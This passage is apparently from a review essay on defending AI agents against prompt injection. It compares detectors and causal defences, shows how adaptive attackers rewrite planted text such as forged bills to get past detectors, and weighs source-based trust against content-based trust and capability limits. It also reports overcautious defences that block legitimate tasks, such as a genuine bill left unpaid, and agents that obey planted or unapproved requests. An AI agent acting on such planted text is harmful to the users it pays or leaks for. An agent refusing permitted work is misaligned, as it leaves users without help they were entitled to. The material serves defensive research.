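| None | 57.6% | 16.9% | 11.5 |
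| PIGuard | 34.8% | 0.9% | 6.7 |
| PromptArmor | 54.4% | 0.5% | 21.1 |
| MELON | 54.4% | 0.3% | 16.6 |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 0.0% | 165.5 |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0.0% | 32.4 |

AttriGuard matched CaMeL's security in these tests and completed far more tasks. Its lead over the undefended agent may be partly chance, since there were only 92 tasks. With Llama 3.3 70B, it completed slightly fewer tasks than the undefended agent.

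The researchers left out attacks that only change what the agent writes. They also left out requests that let outside text fully determine the harmful action, such as "complete the to-do list in this file". We can therefore learn little from the results about requests like "do what John's email asks".

### Attacks that fit the task

The instructions planted in most benchmarks have nothing to do with the user's task, which makes them easier to recognise. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test, AgentLure, with 40 tasks in which the agent must read something before it can know what to do, and eight attacks written for each task. For example, the user asks the agent to pay the latest electricity bill, and planted text in the bill adds a second payment, disguised as a service charge. Both payments use the same tool, so restricting which tools the agent may use doesn't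 stop the attack.

Their defence, also called ARGUS, combines a judgement of content with a record of what influenced each action:

1. A language model divides everything the agent reads into passages. It labels a passage anomalous if it conflicts with the task or makes a claim that nothing earlier supports.
2. When the agent proposes a consequential action, the software traces each input back to the passages behind it.
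3. If any of those passages is anomalous, a model checks whether the benign passages alone would justify the same input.
4. A last check decides whether the action stays within the task the user set.

The supplier's account number and the amount owed should pass, while the extra charge should fail because its only support is anomalous. ARGUS doesn't need to identify who wrote the bill. It leaves anomalous passages in place because many are harmless and deleting them made the agent less useful.

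| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack | Harmless tasks with a blocked action | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | – | 38.4% |
| InjecGuard, a detector | 12.8% | 90.0% | 20.0% | 28.1% |
| DRIFT | 8.1% | 80.0% | 7.5% | 35.0% |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 7.5% | 34.1% |

ARGUS has the best balance here, though its loss of five percentage points is two tasks out of 40, and the only model tested was GPT-4o-mini. The last column shows that an attacker can often stop the agent from finishing the user's job even when the attack achieves nothing else. Most of the protection came from labelling passages, since the attack success rate rose to 25.0% when Weng and colleagues treated every text as benign.

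The researchers also had the benchmark's four builders rewrite the attacks with full knowledge of ARGUS and a record of how it had handled each one. The overall attack success rate rose only to 5.9%, although it rose from 2.5% to 15.0% for misleading messages passed between agents. The researchers tested one new version of each attack, once, which is an easier test than an attacker who can keep trying.

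### Attackers who keep trying

AutoDojo automates that process, with six rounds of rewriting for each attack. The language model that rewrites the text doesn't know which defence is running and learns only a score:

score(x) = number of user requests on which text x achieves the attacker's goal

These are the results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Fixed attack text | After AutoDojo's rewriting |
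|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter, a language model that removes instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The attack success rate of zero with the fixed text thus showed mainly that PIGuard recognised that text. Evading a detector can weaken an attack, however. When the researchers also revealed PIGuard's scores and the reasons for each failure, the attack success rate fell to 23.4%, because the new texts got past the detector more easily but were worse at directing the agent.

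The agent's model also matters. When Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo to test ROPE and competing defenses on AgentDyn, rewriting raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% with Qwen3-235B, but only from 2.6% to 5.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tried attacks that spread the goal over several emails, calendar entries and files, so that no single item looked hostile. With Qwen3-235B, 25.4% of these succeeded against DRIFT. At most 0.4% succeeded against MELON on any of the three models tested, but agents using MELON completed no more than 26.8% of tasks under attack.

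With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a newer model, the fixed text succeeded less than 10% of the time even without a defence. PIGuard reduced that to zero, and AutoDojo raised it back to 8.2%.

AutoDojo and ROPE share several authors, who have an interest in showing that rival defences fail. But Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had already reached a harsher conclusion in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, using several kinds of automated attack and a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Some of the defences were meant to stop users from making a model break its own rules, and the others to stop prompt injection.

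The tests of the detectors and MELON used a search program that could make up to 800 attempts at each of 80 test cases. A language model wrote the attempts and received the agent's responses. In the detector tests, it also received the detectors' scores.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed text | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 mini: fixed text | GPT-5 mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
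| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Google's Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The search columns show the share of cases in which at least one attempt worked, so they don't give the odds that a single email would work. A stranger sending email wouldn't normally see a detector's scores, although they could open an account with the same product and practise on it.

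Counting individual attempts makes the defences look more useful. In one scenario of the competition, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, but with GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, the share rose from 1.9% to 2.4%. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers but can't be the main protection.

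AttriGuard has done better against this kind of attack. Its designers, He and colleagues, adapted the search program, told it how each defence worked and gave it 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the program succeeded in 82.0% of cases against MELON, 52.5% against PIGuard, 29.5% against PromptArmor and 6.6% (four cases) against AttriGuard. Raising the limit to 500 attempts didn't increase AttriGuard's figure. With Llama 3.3 70B, the program succeeded against AttriGuard in 9.8% of cases. This is the strongest result for a content check against persistent attackers, but the designers were testing their own defence and used a stricter setting than in their main experiments.

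### False alarms and unfinished work

A detector that removes harmless text can stop an agent as effectively as an attack can. In October 2026, *Passing the Test You Trained On* reported that detectors' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to over 90% on tool results that contained no attack.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | Tasks this would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% |
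| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 30.1% | 69.1% |

An agent reads several results for each task, so the errors accumulate. If false alarms were independent, a detector that flagged 30.1% of results would raise at least one false alarm in 66% of tasks with three results. The flagged results contained no instructions. A typical one was a message confirming a password.

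Testing a detector on ordinary text doesn't reveal this problem. Protect AI's detector flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails. Even at 1.2%, 10,000 harmless emails would produce 120 false alarms, probably far more than the number of real attacks. A low false alarm rate also doesn't show that a detector works, because one that never flagged anything would have no false alarms. The two versions of PromptGuard 2 flagged at most 0.6% of AgentDojo's harmless results, but PromptGuard gave little protection in Nasr and colleagues' tests. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) notes that attack success rates don't reflect the harm from false alarms and also depend on how readily the model behind the detector follows planted text.

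When there was no attack, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector reduced the share of tasks completed by between a quarter and a half on every model in AutoDojo's tests on AgentDojo. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, PIGuard reduced it from 89.5% to 54.4%, a large loss for protection against a fixed attack text that seldom worked anyway. On AgentDyn, agents using Protect AI's detector completed only 1.7% of tasks.

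Judges can also block actions that the user's task requires. In one of ROPE's comparison tests, a user asked the agent to download a document that Lily had shared by email, summarise it and send her the summary. DRIFT had made its checklist before the agent read anything, so the checklist contained a guess at Lily's address. When the agent found the real address in her email, DRIFT blocked the reply because the address didn't match the guess, and the summary went to the wrong address. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo, DRIFT reduced the share of tasks completed from 70.2% to 45.6%.

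Causal tests are prone to false alarms on long tasks because every legitimate call has to pass a rerun. With AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B completed about 20% fewer travel tasks, some of which needed up to 18 tool calls. He et al. suggest asking the user about a flagged call instead of blocking it.

### Misled judges and ordinary-looking text

Some content checks fail because the attacker's text influences the model doing the checking. Ma and colleagues criticize DRIFT and Task Shield for this, since their judges read the attacker's text when deciding. The rise in attacks against DRIFT fits this explanation, but the figures don't separate cases where the judge was misled from cases where the harmful action simply looked reasonable.

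Better design can reduce this weakness. AttriGuard's final judge sees the request, the proposed call and the calls from the rerun, but not the web page or email. The search program tried to influence both this judge and the model that rewrites outside text, but none of its attempts worked, according to He and colleagues.

No such change helps when the harmful text is something an honest person might have written. After PIGuard blocked the planted instruction in the December bill, AutoDojo produced a version that read like an ordinary bill with new payment details. PIGuard left it untouched, and the agent paid the attacker and reported that the bill was settled. Google's detector had missed the planted text in Miggo's calendar attack for a similar reason.

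Suppose the plumber and a thief could each send exactly the same email, x, announcing a new account number. A detector that sees only the text has to treat both emails alike:

P(flag | x from the plumber) = P(flag | x from the thief) = f

A detector that flags the same share f of the plumber's emails and the thief's raises a false alarm on f of the plumber's and misses 1 − f of the thief's. The two error rates add up to 1, however capable the detector is. Forged records cause a similar problem for a judge that sees only what the agent sees, because a payment to John's supposed account appears to serve the user's request.

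The problem is worst when the user leaves most of the decision to outside text. After AutoDojo rewrote them, attacks on GPT-4o-mini protected by PIGuard succeeded 54.2% of the time on these action-open requests and 17.3% of the time on fully specified ones, although the 54.2% figure comes from only 24 attacks.

Causal tests have the same limit. Every attack that got past AttriGuard in the search tests was meant to make the agent visit a particular website, which could pass for a sensible way to learn more about the user's task. The agent still chose to visit the site after AttriGuard had weakened the text, so AttriGuard allowed the call. If a user asks the agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice, AttriGuard would probably also allow a payment to the account on a false invoice, because the user asked for a payment and the weakened text still contains the thief's account number. To catch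 the fraud, the agent needs a fact from another source, such as the account the user paid last time.

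## Should trust follow the source, the content or neither?

Comparing an invoice's account number with the one the user paid last time is a good way to detect a false invoice. But a user who has just moved house has never paid the new electricity company, so their agent must decide whether to trust the account number on the first bill without an earlier payment to compare it with. Some researchers would have the agent check who supplied the number, and others would have it judge whether the bill makes sense in context. A third group would rely on neither test and instead limit what an agent can do once it has read anything from outside.

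### Verified identity

An attacker can choose every word of an email but can't send it from John's account without breaking in. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* that nothing in a text shows whether an authenticated user wrote it. A classifier that reads only the text therefore can't reliably determine this, however well it is trained.

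One paper examines all 45 attack goals in AgentDojo and WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, and finds for each an ordinary situation in which a real user would ask for the same thing. A user applying for a visa might want their passport and bank details sent to an outside address, and a tenant might change the recipient of a regular payment because the landlord's bank details have changed. These examples show that such requests can be legitimate, but not that they often are. If most requests to send passport details to a stranger come from thieves, the content of a request is still useful evidence of an attack, though not conclusive.

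At every step, Siu and colleagues would check not only who gave the command but also whether that person authorised the overall task, whether the next action serves the task, and whether information stays where it belongs. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to order groceries within a weekly budget, and the agent adds an expensive blender. The command came from the right person and the task hasn't changed, but the purchase doesn't serve it. An agent can use identity to decide who may give orders, but the other checks need some judgement of what the orders mean.

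Mowshowitz applies the rule to facts as well as orders. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, he reads the constitution as telling Claude not to trust information unless it trusts the source, and he thinks the point is important enough to include. The constitution's own wording allows for degrees of trust. Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites.

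Mowshowitz gives a reason for strictness in his discussion of users who claim to be nurses to get information about overdoses. People find out which claims work and tell others, so he would trust only signals that are hard to fake, and would want a procedure that still works when everyone knows it. The same reasoning applies to an inbox. If agents accept plausible explanations, a thief who learns this only has to write one. Checking for John's verified address would force the thief to break into John's account, even if he knew about the check.

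### Content in context

A trusted person can pass on hostile text, as Bob did with his article, and a stranger may have a fact the agent needs. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should act depends on whether the approval is real. A defence that blocks all influence from outside content would also make the agent ignore a genuine approval.

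One proposal is to judge an agent's actions by "contextual integrity", Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. The agent would consider who made the request, who will receive the result, whose information or interests are at stake, what kind of information or action is involved, and under what conditions the action is permitted. The source is one of these five considerations, so it matters but doesn't decide the outcome alone.

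In an experiment with 100 scenarios, a colleague sent the agent an email containing two requests. The user had authorised the first kind, such as updating a tracker, but not the second, which meant writing to someone outside the organisation. A check on the sender would have passed both requests, because the same genuine colleague had made them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the unapproved request in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user also said that outside messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

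Models also did better when they had seen what the user normally permits. In another 300 scenarios, the user let a colleague make one kind of request, and the colleague then made a different kind. Without any earlier exchanges, the three models tested complied with the second kind 29.9% to 36.2% of the time. After up to ten ordinary requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 7.0% of the time and the other two about 24%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an attacker who takes part in the early exchanges could use them to change what the agent treats as normal.

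Detectors that read an email in isolation still do poorly. The researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed only in one clause, a claim of authority that only one email in each pair contained. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard did about as well as chance at telling the paired emails apart. Training a model to resist planted instructions didn't help either. When the user had asked only for a summary, an ordinary Llama model still replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, and a version trained with SecAlign replied to 88.2%.

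Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no policy can avoid every error. A detector faced this problem with the plumber's email and the thief's identical copy. The researchers' proof extends it to everything an agent can observe, including its history, its memory and the results of any checks. If a genuine case and a fraud leave the agent with the same verified evidence and the same unverified claims, it has to treat them alike. However, the proof doesn't establish that such a pair exists for every task. For example, an agent that looked up the refund in the department's own records could tell whether the approval was real. Most of the researchers' successful attacks depended on statements whose origin the agent couldn't verify, so they suggest that the model should reason about context while another part of the system verifies claims. This brings them closer to Siu and colleagues than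 the titles of the two papers suggest.

### Limits that assume the agent will be fooled

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that models can't reliably rank instructions by source, and attack detectors that screen content don't make up for this. Vendors advertise that their products catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security, where attackers can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. He advises people who connect tools themselves never to combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

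Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three has to work under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes payments and deletions as well as leaks. For example, it would cover Gemini's deletion of an appointment in response to a planted invitation, although no data left the account.

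Meta describes three ways to stop a spam email from making an assistant forward the user's inbox. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without real private data, or send only messages that go to trusted recipients or that a person has checked. None of these requires deciding whether a particular email is hostile, but the first still depends on the source, because the assistant has to verify who sent each email.

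An agent can also switch between configurations, for example by searching the web first and then permanently losing the ability to communicate before it opens private files. That works for private research but not for "sort out my week", where the agent has to reply after reading both the invitation and the calendar. Meta meant the rule to apply until models could reliably detect and refuse planted instructions. Models have become much more resistant since October 2025, but the rule includes no threshold for what counts as reliable.

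OpenAI came to a similar conclusion by comparing prompt injection with social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving away information or access. Its *Understanding prompt injections* classes prompt injection as a type of social engineering. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), recognising a well-developed attack is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. Companies already have this problem with customer-service staff, who give refunds to people who may be lying. They expect some staff to be misled, so their software caps refunds and flags suspicious emails. ChatGPT likewise has a mechanism to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, and it then shows the user what would be sent or blocks the transmission.

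The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls it misleading to compare prompt injection with scams and social engineering. One difference certainly makes caps less effective. A lie that fools one employee may not fool the next, but many users' agents run on the same model, so a text that fools one agent may fool thousands. A cap on each refund or payment therefore doesn't limit the total.

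### The electricity bill

The bill payment that ROPE blocked is a good test case because there was no attacker. The user asked the agent to visit the electricity company's website, get the bill and pay it. They said that the bill contained the payment instructions and that a particular file held their own account information. The agent opened the site, submitted the user's email address and downloaded the bill. It then proposed a payment of 1,810 to the account number in the bill, and ROPE blocked it.

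Ma and colleagues require a value to have both integrity and authorisation. The user had clearly authorised the agent to use the bill, but the bill had no signature or other mark tying it to the company, and the account number appeared nowhere else. If a thief had changed the number, ROPE would have had the same evidence, so it has to treat the genuine number and a false one alike. The agent received only a message that it couldn't use the payment tool, with no mention of the account number, and the bill went unpaid.

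Refusing was the less costly error, but only if the user learned in time that the payment had failed and what they needed to check. An unpaid bill may lead to a late fee, while paying a thief loses the whole amount and the user still owes the company.

An agent that judged the bill by its context would probably have paid, since the document came from the place the user had named and contained the request the user expected. It would also have paid a well-made forgery. Under the Rule of Two, the agent would have needed the user's approval, but a user who sent the agent to find the account number can't tell by looking at the number whether it is right.

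To decide, the agent needs a second piece of evidence with a different origin. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes how an employee compares an invoice with the purchase order and the company's record of the supplier, and escalates anything unusual. A household rarely has a purchase order, but it may have a welcome letter from the electricity company, and some banks compare the payee's name with the name on the account. If any of these confirmed the number, the agent could pay and save the number for next time.

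### Four cases

The table applies each approach in its plain form to the bill and to three other cases. In the second case, a thief has taken over a colleague's account and sent new bank details for a deposit. In the third, a stranger replaces a wrong train time in a shared travel plan with the right one. In the fourth, a seller makes a true claim about its product to sell it.

| Case | Approach | Verdict | Error risked | Who bears it |
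|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bill | Source | Refuse to pay | A genuine bill goes unpaid | The user, and the company waiting for its money |
| Electricity bill | Context | Pay | A forged bill gets paid | The user, who still owes the company |
| Electricity bill | Limits | Ask the user | The user approves a false number | The user |
| Hijacked account | Source | Pay, if the user named the colleague as the source | The thief's number passes as the colleague's | The user, and whoever should have received the deposit |
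| Hijacked account | Context | Question the new details | A plausible explanation passes, or a genuine change causes delay | The user, or the honest colleague |
| Hijacked account | Limits | Ask the user, or cap the amount | The user approves because the sender is genuine | The user, up to any cap |
| Stranger's correction | Source | Ignore it | The agent plans around the wrong time | Everyone on the trip |
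| Stranger's correction | Context | Accept it if other evidence agrees | The other evidence repeats the same mistake | Everyone on the trip |
| Stranger's correction | Limits | Mention it but change nothing | The user overlooks it, or believes a false one | Everyone on the trip |
| Seller's claim | Source | Give it little weight | The user misses a suitable product | The user and the honest seller |
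| Seller's claim | Context | Accept it if the facts support it | True but selective facts decide the purchase | The user and rival sellers |
| Seller's claim | Limits | Recommend, but don't buy without approval | The user approves a slanted recommendation | The user and rival sellers |

The hijacked account is the hardest case for anyone who trusts by source. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, measure how exposed a policy is by the number of people whose credentials a thief would have to control. They call this the authority cut:

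κ(x) = the size of the smallest group whose joint approval authorises action x

If the colleague can authorise the deposit alone, κ is 1 and one stolen account is enough. If the payment needs approval from any two of three people, κ is 2, but only if each person controls their own credentials. If a thief can use one colleague's mailbox to reset another's password, the second approval adds little. Even two valid signatures show only that the right accounts approved a claim. In a test with Llama 4 Maverick, a false claim could pass the software's check if it had a valid approval from a compromised signer.

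A verified identity can also make a model less cautious. When Zhu and colleagues added an authenticated sender with delegated authority, Claude Sonnet 5 became 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to choose the requested action when the claim behind it was false, and the increase was similar when the claim was true. The model saw the same text in both cases and could not tell them apart, so the test measured its reliance on the sender rather than its ability to detect lies.

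The stranger's correction shows why "don't trust information unless you trust the source" is too strict if an agent takes it literally. The correction can prompt the agent to look up the train in the operator's timetable, which it might not have done otherwise, and the agent then relies on the timetable rather than the stranger. ROPE allows this because it restricts only sensitive values, so the agent may still read the correction and mention it.

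Checking a claim against other sources works only if those sources are independent. *LaunderBench* (2026) describes an agent that reports a town's founding date as widely documented because every page it found gives the same year. All of those pages trace back to one anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. Pages that copy the same source are no stronger evidence than that source alone, so the agent has to count independent sources rather than pages.

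Models also seem to scrutinise text less when it agrees with them. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), four models gave more weight to a statement's source when the statement competed with a given action than when it supported the action. An explicit rule about which sources had authority reduced the influence of untrusted support, but much of it remained. It may therefore be more dangerous for a stranger to confirm a wrong train time than to dispute the right one.

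### Who may say what about whom

The seller's claim is true and comes from a known source, but the agent still has to decide how much weight to give it. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, suggest asking whether the speaker has standing, meaning that it is entitled to make that claim about that subject. A seller has standing to describe its own coffee filters, but not to say that a rival has stopped making filters.

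The test used software package registries, the public catalogues from which programmers download reusable code. An agent had to choose between two packages. The publisher of one had falsely written in that package's description that the other was no longer under development. The description contained no instructions, and the registry's own data, such as release dates, favoured the other package.

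The researchers argue that three common kinds of check give the right answer here and still let the false claim through. A check on origin shows that a genuine publisher wrote in its own entry. A check on influence shows that the description affected the choice, as descriptions are meant to. A check on the action shows that the agent installed a package, as the user asked. None of the twelve defences they examined closely checked whether the publisher was entitled to speak about its competitor.

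Their rule does. Write s for the speaker, u for the subject of the claim and p for the kind of statement, such as whether a product is still available:

admissible(s, u, p) if s = u, or if s ∈ authority(p)

The set authority(p) contains those whom the platform has designated to make that kind of statement about others. For instance, the registry can mark a package as discontinued. The rule can be applied without checking whether a claim is true, but a language model has to extract the claims from ordinary prose and may make mistakes.

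Telling the agent who is speaking would be a simpler remedy, but it failed. These are the results with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 72 attacks and 353 ordinary pairs of packages:

| What the software does | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary choices that change | Description text kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the publisher as the speaker | 72 of 72 | 6.2% | 100% |
| Also warns that descriptions are unverified | 51 of 72 | 9.3% | 100% |
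| Marks the suspect sentence as unverified and not to be relied on | 3 of 72 | 2.8% | 100% |
| Removes the suspect sentence | 0 of 72 | 2.6% | 85.9% |
| Removes the whole description | 0 of 72 | 21.0% | 0% |

With only the speaker named, the agent would repeat that the publisher had said the rival was finished, then reason as though it were. Marking the sentence sometimes backfired because the agent mistook the notice for the registry's own warning about the honest package. (The researchers judged the last two changes to ordinary choices more strictly than the third. Judged in the same way, removing a sentence changed 1.7% of choices and marking it 2.8%.)

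The attack works better in some settings than in others. Across 13 further models it succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, and it still succeeded in 10.3% of those cases after the sentence was removed. When an agent chose between shop listings by their star ratings, false claims changed at most 6.8% of its choices. They changed 52.0% in another group's shopping scenarios, where the choice depended on whether a cheaper product was still available. The agent could see the ratings but had nothing to compare with the claim about availability.

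The rule flagged 6 of 645 ordinary pairs. When two models each screened the same 600 pairs, one flagged six and the other four, with only two pairs in common. So an individual verdict is less reliable than the low overall rate suggests.

Standing admits everything the seller in the table says about its own product, including exaggerations, so the agent still needs to check those claims against reviews or specifications. The rule would also remove a competitor's correct warning that a product was dangerous, unless the platform had given the competitor authority over safety claims. Louck and colleagues would add recognised security teams to the list of those with standing to give security warnings. Whoever keeps the list gains power over which claims reach agents, and a shop that sells its own products alongside other people's would have a conflict of interest if it kept the list.

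### Combining the three

These positions conflict less if each is applied to a different question. The source determines who has authority over the agent. Comparing the content with other evidence helps show whether a statement is reliable. The stakes determine how much evidence the agent needs before it acts, and which actions it should be unable to take.

Parts of this view appear in all three camps. Siu and colleagues let an operator make each check as coarse or as strict as the risk requires. OpenAI advises companies not to let untrusted content alone authorise consequential actions, and to strengthen controls as the possible impact grows. It measures that impact by the most serious thing an agent can complete before someone else must make an independent decision.

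On this view, the user's request gives the agent authority to pay the electricity company. The bill supplies a possible account number but gives the agent no authority. Because a mistaken payment is hard to reverse, if the user has never paid that account, the agent needs to confirm the number with a source other than the bill. The dentist's email needs much less checking. If the sender's address matches the one in the user's contacts and the new time is free, the agent can move the appointment, since a phone call would fix a mistake.

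Ordinary software should decide whether an action is authorized. When Zhu and colleagues gave agents invalid approvals, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick still requested the protected action in more than half of the trials. The software that checked the approvals blocked all of these requests. A model can weigh the evidence for an account number, but it shouldn't be able to waive the approval check.

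A serious objection is that authority and reliability are hard to separate. AIRGuard, a defence that Louck and colleagues discuss, follows the principle that "untrusted resources may inform reasoning, but they must not authorize side effects". The false claim about a rival package only informs the agent's reasoning, yet it determines what the agent installs. The refund email is harder to handle because "the department head has approved this" is a factual statement about authority. An agent that treated it as ordinary information might find it plausible and pay. A claim that someone has given permission therefore needs the same proof as permission itself, and the agent should get that proof from the department head or an approvals system.

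Stakes are also hard to measure. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription it needs is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. Small amounts can also add up, and some harm involves no money. For example, an agent that discloses one line of a private file can't take the disclosure back.

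### When should the agent ask?

Asking the user looks like the natural answer to uncertainty, but it has a price. Let q be the chance that a value is false given the evidence so far, L the loss if the agent acts on it, e the share of false values that the user would approve anyway, and c the cost of the interruption. Compared with acting at once, asking is worthwhile when:

c < q × (1 − e) × L

To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose one account number in a thousand is false, users approve half of the false ones, and an interruption is as bad for the user as losing 50p. Asking about a £120 bill prevents an average loss of 6p, so the agent should pay without asking. Asking about a £2,000 deposit prevents an average loss of £1, so the agent should ask. The threshold is £1,000, where asking prevents an average loss of exactly 50p.

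A thief who knew the limit would send bills for £990. The share of false bills just below the limit would then rise, and the calculation behind it would no longer hold. Mowshowitz's test, whether a procedure still works when everyone knows about it, applies here too. A limit on the total the agent can pay to new accounts in a month would be harder to exploit than a limit on each payment. It would also be sensible for the agent to ask the user to confirm every new payee, whatever the amount, and not ask again about that account.

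The agent could still ask many questions. If it had asked the user whenever ROPE refused a value for lack of a trusted source, it would have interrupted about one in five of Ma and colleagues' tests without attacks. Benchmark tasks rely on outside text more than many everyday requests do, so a real user might see fewer questions. But people who face many questions probably read each one less carefully, which raises e and makes every question less useful. Meta acknowledges that its own rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning.

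Users can reduce the questions by being more specific at the start. The Decoder reports that OpenAI advises against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". A specific request helps with authority, because it narrows what a stranger's text could plausibly add to the task. It helps less with reliability, since a user can't specify an account number they don't know. It also makes the agent somewhat less convenient.

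The wording of a question also matters. "Pay £120 to the account ending in 4471?" encourages the user to say yes. It is better to ask, "This number appears only in the bill, and you haven't paid it before. Does it match your welcome letter?", because this shows the user what is uncertain and how to resolve it. Ordinary software can write the second question from provenance records.

Some tasks run when nobody is available to approve them. Meta concedes that its rule fits poorly with background work, where human approval is disruptive or ineffective, and always-on agents do much of their work in the background. An agent working overnight can draft a reply, hold an appointment and prepare a payment for the user to confirm in the morning, but if the payment was for an electricity bill due at midnight, the user will owe a late fee.
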